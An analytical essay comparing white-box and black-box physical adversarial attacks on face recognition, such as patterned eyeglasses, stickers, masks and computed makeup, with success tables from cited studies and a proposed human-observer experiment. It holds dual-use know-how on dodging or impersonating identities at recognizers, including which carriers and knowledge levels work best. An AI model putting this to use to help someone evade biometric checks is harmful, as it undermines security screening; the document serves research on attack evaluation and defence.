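Papers usually report the difference in success between white-box and black-box attacks on a fixed carrier. That difference doesn't measure how much stealth an attacker gains from knowing the model. In an invented example, white-box glasses succeed in 90% of attempts and black-box glasses of the same size in 50%, and observers detect both at a rate of 60%. The black-box attacker then tries to match the white-box success rate by using bolder colors or larger frames, but the 40-point gap doesn't show how much those changes would affect detection.

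| Invented case | Detection rate when black-box glasses reach 90% success | Advantage at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises steeply as the glasses get bolder | 64% | 4 points |
| Success rises slowly | 90% | 30 points |
| Success levels off at 70% | They never reach it | No value |

All three cases start from the same 40-point gap in success. To convert the gap, one needs to know how quickly black-box success rises with visibility. If the gap is ΔS and each extra point of human detection brings k points of success, then

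A ≈ ΔS / k

In the steep case k is 10, and in the slow one it is about 1.3.

Real curves of this kind are scarce. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) has a partial one showing how often a face recognizer errs as an adversarial patch covers more of the image. The last column is for a recognizer trained on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles.

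| Share of image covered | Errors, ordinary recognizer | Errors, defended recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 58.8% | 2.2% |
| 15% | 80.6% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 90.2% | 18.8% |
| 25% | 94.3% | 75.8% |

Raising the ordinary recognizer's error rate from 19% to 59% requires the patch to cover another 5% of the image, while raising it from 81% to 94% requires another 10%. Closing a small gap in success near the top of the curve can therefore require more area than closing a large gap lower down. Against the defended recognizer, a patch achieves little until it covers about a fifth of the image. Area is only a proxy for visibility, and the table doesn't show how often people would notice each patch.

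### The argument from size

The usual case for a white-box stealth advantage has four premises:

1. Knowing the internals allows a smaller change for the same success.
2. A smaller change is less visible.
3. The saving survives printing and capture by a camera.
4. The attacker spends the saving on stealth, and not on reliability or a harder target.

For attacks that alter image files, there is good evidence that knowing the model's internals lets an attacker make a smaller change, but this advantage shrinks as a black-box attacker makes more queries. In the comparison of attacks on ArcFace, the black-box change was about 17 times as large as the white-box change after 1,000 queries and 1.3 times as large after 100,000.

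For worn carriers, researchers have mostly measured how the attacker's knowledge affects success. In their FACESEC tests, Tong and colleagues trained five recognizers to identify 100 people and attacked each recognizer with four levels of knowledge. An attacker with no knowledge computed the pattern on four other types of network, trained on different photographs of the same people. One who knew only the training data trained those four types of network on the target recognizer's photographs. One who knew only the architecture trained the target's type of network on different photographs, and one with full knowledge could reproduce the target exactly. The table gives dodging rates averaged over the five recognizers.

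| Type of change | No knowledge | Training data | Architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole image | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Eyeglass frames | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Knowing the architecture helped much more than knowing the training data in 19 of the 20 combinations of recognizer and type of change. An attacker who correctly guesses which published design a company uses may therefore get much of the benefit of full access.

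The setup may exaggerate this difference. The researchers built each recognizer by adding a final layer to a public, pretrained network and training it further. If they built the attacker's copy the same way, an attacker who "knew the architecture" also started from the same parameters. But shared parameters can't explain the whole difference, because tests on separately trained public networks mostly showed a difference in the same direction.

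Full access to the model added 22 points for faint noise, compared with 72 for masks, 88 for glasses and 95 for stickers, all of which people can wear. The type of system also matters. Glasses computed without any knowledge of VGGFace evaded it 23% of the time when it identified faces from a set of 100 people, but 79% of the time when it compared pairs of photographs using a strict threshold.

Tong and colleagues fixed the area of each carrier and let the pattern on it take any color. They added the carriers digitally and didn't ask anyone to judge how the results looked. The black-box glasses could already use the full range of colors, so an attacker couldn't raise their 11% success rate much by making them bolder. A black-box attacker would need larger frames, a better surrogate or queries to the target to reach 99%, which may be impossible on frames of the size tested. If both attackers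 needed only an 11% success rate, the white-box attacker could probably use much plainer glasses, but the study doesn't show how much plainer.

It is reasonable to assume that a smaller change is less visible when the method and the kind of pattern stay the same. With one query-based attack, Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues found that people noticed more altered faces as the limit on the change rose. The assumption is a poor guide for comparing different methods, as the two attacks with equal structural dissimilarity showed. It is weaker still for glasses, since capping the pixel changes on the 2016 designs didn't make them look more real.

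### What printing does to the saving

*Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (Singh, Araki and Kakizaki, 2022) tested whether small changes survive printing. In its scenario, an attacker submits an altered photograph when enrolling in a system, and the system later accepts a different person as a match for it. Whoever checks the photograph might notice the alteration.

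In one white-box experiment, researchers added noise to the whole face at seven strengths, with limits from 2% to 100% of the range of pixel values. At each strength, they printed three images that had fooled the recognizer as digital files, then photographed the prints. The attack succeeded more often after printing as the noise got stronger, but the researchers judged by eye that the images also became more conspicuous.

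Printing therefore sets a minimum strength, which can remove the white-box attacker's advantage of needing a smaller change. Suppose a white-box attack on an image file needs a change of 2 steps and a black-box attack needs 6, but the printer loses anything below 20. Both attackers then have to use 20. These numbers are invented, but the real situation is probably similar for faint noise. The advantage is more likely to survive on eyeglass frames, where the rough estimates were 26 steps for a white-box attack and 78 for an attacker with 1,000 queries. Both changes are strong enough to print, but they are also easy to see, so the smaller one might not look any more ordinary.

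White-box access also doesn't show the attacker how the printer, lighting or camera will change the pattern. An attacker can learn some of this by testing prints on any recognizer. Without such tests, a pattern tuned to fine details of one network may lose more of its effect when printed than a broader pattern computed on several networks.

### What attackers do with the saving

An attacker who gains an advantage from knowing the model need not use it for stealth. At an unattended gate, they would do better to use it for reliability. Even someone passing a guard might prefer a pattern that works in every pose, or one that impersonates a particular employee, to glasses that look slightly more normal. Researchers make a similar choice in most of their attacks, because they compete on success rates.

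Another attack by Singh and colleagues, for example, combines an eyeglass-shaped pattern with weaker noise over the rest of the face, changing more of the photograph to succeed more often. Wei and colleagues list it as Physical AX in their 2026 survey and describe the added noise as imperceptible. When printed, the combination and a new way of smoothing the pattern together succeeded on average 2.39 times as often as the conventional eyeglass pattern in white-box tests and 4.74 times as often in black-box tests.

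These ratios are easy to misread. Each compares the new method with an older one under the same kind of knowledge, so neither measures the effect of knowing the internals. The larger ratio doesn't even mean that black-box attacks gained more. If the conventional glasses had succeeded 40% of the time in white-box tests and 10% in black-box ones, the new method would have reached about 96% and 47%. That would be a gain of 56 points for the white-box attack and 37 for the black-box one. (The paper shows the actual rates only in charts.)

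The added noise may also have been visible to someone checking the photograph. Singh and colleagues explain that printing cancels out the faintest noise, and that stronger noise works better but is harder to hide. The added noise greatly improved success after printing, so it was probably strong.

Wei and colleagues treat conspicuousness separately from success, because a method that draws attention or suspicion may be unusable in public however well it fools the recognizer. A privacy-minded wearer might accept a lower success rate in exchange for plainer glasses. But attackers with different aims would use the advantage of knowing the model in different ways, so it doesn't lead to one fixed gain in stealth.

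### The argument from slack

Observers can see a pair of patterned glasses whether the pattern is weak or strong, and they are more likely to care whether the glasses look like something people wear. An attacker who knows the model's internals can find patterns that work by a wide margin, then give up some of that margin to make the pattern look smooth or natural. An attacker who knows less finds fewer working patterns and may have to accept one that looks strange.

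In symbols, the attacker wants to find the pattern p that will

maximize N(p) subject to S(p) ≥ s

where N(p) is how ordinary the pattern looks and S(p) is how often it fools the recognizer. The set of patterns that meet the condition is the same for every attacker, because it depends only on the recognizer and the conditions at the camera. Knowledge helps the attacker search that set. With enough queries, a black-box attacker could in principle find the same glasses as a white-box one, and the advantage would disappear.

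White-box attacks that use glasses seem to leave room for making the pattern less conspicuous. In tests by Tong and colleagues, they dodged recognition 99% of the time when the pattern didn't have to look like anything. Sharif and colleagues used some of that room to make their generated glasses imitate real designs, and people judged 49% of the digital ones to be real.

Singh and colleagues provide more direct evidence about smoothness. The conventional penalty discourages every difference between neighboring pixels from the start of the search, while theirs applies only once both pixels have moved beyond a set threshold from their starting values. This leaves the search freer early on. The table gives the patterns' average roughness, measured by total variation, and the share of successful image files that still worked after printing, averaged here over four ways of generating them.

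| Pattern | Average roughness | Still worked after printing |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses, no smoothing | 39.3 | 30% |
| Glasses, conventional smoothing | 19.4 | 36% |
| Glasses, new smoothing | 20.9 | 39% |
| Glasses and noise, conventional smoothing | 20.3 | 77% |
| Glasses and noise, new smoothing | 22.8 | 82% |

In white-box tests on image files, glasses with the new smoothing had patterns only about half as rough as glasses with no smoothing, yet they succeeded almost as often, as expected from the argument from slack. Conventional smoothing, however, lowered white-box success.

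The black-box results fit the argument less well, because the new smoothing made the attack more successful. In image files, black-box glasses made with it were 1.8 times as successful as unsmoothed ones and 2.88 times as successful as conventionally smoothed ones, so conventional smoothing cut success to about 63% of the unsmoothed level. The researchers attribute the new method's gain partly to its smoothing penalty, which keeps the pattern from depending too closely on the network used to compute it. Similarly, Kaznacheev and colleagues found that their gray, symmetrical forehead patch did better than less restricted ones.

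The paper gives the average roughness for each kind of pattern but doesn't separate white-box from black-box patterns, so readers can't tell which attacker produced the smoother glasses. The glasses had the same area in both attacks. No outside observers judged the results.

### A natural look without the internals

Makeup is a harder test, because the attacker can demand much more than smoothness. *ImU*, by An, Yao and colleagues, uses StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers. The method finds the list that reproduces each of several photographs of the attacker in different poses. It then searches for one set of changes that, added to every list, makes the recognizer identify all the resulting faces as the target. To keep the faces natural, it limits how much each number can change in proportion to how much that number varies across ordinary generated faces.

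The same method works whether or not the attacker knows the model's internals. A white-box attacker uses gradients. A black-box attacker uses a genetic algorithm if the system names a person and returns a confidence score. If the system compares pairs of photographs, the black-box attacker develops the attack on three other recognizers and relies on it transferring to the target. The study covers ten recognizers, six that name a person and four that compare photographs.

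On the six that identify a person, the white-box attack succeeded nearly every time, and the black-box attack succeeded at least 90% of the time on all but one. This gap is far smaller than the gap for glasses in FACESEC. The reason may be that a search through realistic faces depends less on the recognizer's gradients, or that this black-box attacker could query the target, which those in FACESEC could not.

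The targets were also easy, because each attacker tried to pass only for the 20 people the recognizer already rated as most similar to them. When An and colleagues tried targets from the whole list, average success fell to about 44%. Printed-glasses patterns, which did not have to look natural, reached about 51%. An attacker has little margin for error against a random target, and requiring a natural look lowers the success rate somewhat.

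In another test, replacing the naturalness limit with an ordinary limit on Euclidean distance raised the success rate from 93.75% to 100% but worsened the image quality score from about 49 to 56. The score adds total variation to a measure of how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs, so lower is better. It doesn't measure how often an attack is detected, so it's unclear what a change of 7 would mean for a guard.

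An and colleagues charted this score, a stand-in for visibility, separately for white-box and black-box attacks. They didn't compare the two at equal success rates, and their human studies didn't compare them. In one study, 240 people compared the makeup with printed glasses, and "about 70% more users" found the glasses more noticeable, which could mean a split of 85% to 15% or of about 63% to 37%. In the other, all 100 people who looked at the altered faces recognized the attacker rather than the target, and about 95% could match the same makeup across two poses.

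The black-box version also worked on real skin in a few examples. The researchers trained a Clarifai classifier on about 2,000 photographs of eight people, and cosmetology students applied the computed makeup to an attacker. In four photographs, the classifier's confidence that the attacker was the target rose from at most 0.03 to between 0.92 and 0.98. The main visible changes were pinker skin and lips and shorter, arched eyebrows. In a comparison using digital images on Face++, the second commercial service, the attack did better than *Adv-Makeup*.

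These results suggest that knowing the model's internals improves stealth most when the target is moderately hard to fool. It matters less for easy targets, because a black-box attacker can also fool them with something that looks natural, and for very hard targets, because a white-box attacker has no room to make the attack look natural either. Sharif and colleagues saw a sign of this problem with hard targets when people mistook fewer of the glasses for real ones if the glasses had to fool a more difficult recognizer. Nobody has tested the whole pattern across easy, medium and hard targets.

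The argument also doesn't apply where the attacker can't change how the carrier looks, as with an everyday sticker.

### How close existing studies come

No study appears to have used human observers to measure how much less visible white-box attacks are than black-box attacks when both use the same carrier and succeed equally often. Such a study may exist under another name, since researchers use "stealth" and "imperceptibility" to mean several things.

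The gap is unsurprising given how the field usually measures attacks. Wang and colleagues' survey of physical attacks sets out four metrics, none of which involves a human observer: success rate, cosine similarity, number of queries and the recognizer's average confidence. Its table of 40 attacks lists no strategy for avoiding notice for 22 of them. This undercounts the attacks that tried to avoid notice, because the 22 include the generated glasses, which were designed mainly to look ordinary.

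Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues came closest to the required curve by plotting human detection against success for several digital attacks on faces. They argued that success rates alone are an incomplete measure. All their attacks were black-box. They could have measured the stealth advantage of knowing the model, at least for digital attacks, by also testing a white-box attack on the same photographs with the same kind of observers.

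*Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also comes close to testing the effect of knowing the model. It uses behavioral tests and brain scans to compare how people and networks respond to white-box and black-box noise. But its black-box category includes blur and random specks, added until the network makes a mistake. An attacker with query access or a surrogate model can do much better, so the study compares computed noise with arbitrary noise more than it compares two levels of knowledge.

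Black-box attackers can also try to make their changes less visible. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) presents a query attack designed to distort images less, and compares it with six other black-box attacks. Ten people each looked at 100 sets of images and chose which of two attacked versions was less distorted. An experiment that compared a carefully disguised white-box attack with an older, cruder query attack would find the white-box attack much less visible, but much of that advantage would come from the disguise rather than from knowledge of the model.

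### The missing experiment

A fair test would use one carrier, such as eyeglass frames of a single shape, made from the same materials. Three versions of the same attack would compute patterns for the frames: a white-box version, a transfer version that uses only surrogate models, and a query version limited to a fixed number of queries. All three would use the same set of real designs, follow the same rules for smoothness and realism, and be tuned with equal effort. Running the query version with several limits, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, would show how quickly the white-box advantage shrinks.

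The researchers would need to test each version at several settings, from plain to bold, to plot its success rate against how often people detect it. They could narrow down the settings in simulation first. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) describes a suitable 3D face model, which reproduces the same poses and physical conditions for every patch. The researchers would then have to measure the final success rates with people wearing the glasses in front of a camera.

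*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) shows how to make such a comparison fair, although it used ordinary photographs instead of faces. The researchers attacked the same 80 photographs with two methods, using settings at which both worked reliably. Including the originals, the study had 240 images and 35 participants. In a test of glasses, each person would likewise wear all three versions, so that differences between faces didn't affect the result.

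The white-box and black-box versions of the attack would need closely matched success rates. With 100 independent attempts and a success rate near 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If success rises two points for each one-point rise in detection, an 8-point mismatch in success would shift the measured stealth advantage by 4 points. About 400 attempts would halve both figures. Many frames of one wearer provide much less information than the same number of separate attempts, so the study would need a range of wearers, targets and recognizers. If one version never reached the chosen success rate, the researchers should report that, because dropping its failures would hide the cases where knowledge of the model matters most.

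Neither the observers nor the staff who show them the glasses should know which version is being shown or that the study concerns face recognition. The observers should also see ordinary patterned glasses. Each observer could first say whether anything about the wearer stood out, then judge whether the glasses were a real design. The first task is closer to what a guard does, and the second would allow a comparison with the earlier ratings of glasses.

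Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% with the usual 80% statistical power would take about 350 independent judgments for each version, and detecting one between 60% and 65% would take nearly 1,500. An online study using photographs or video could practically collect that many. When people meet the wearer in person, each observer can give only one unprompted answer, so detecting a small advantage would require a large number of observers.
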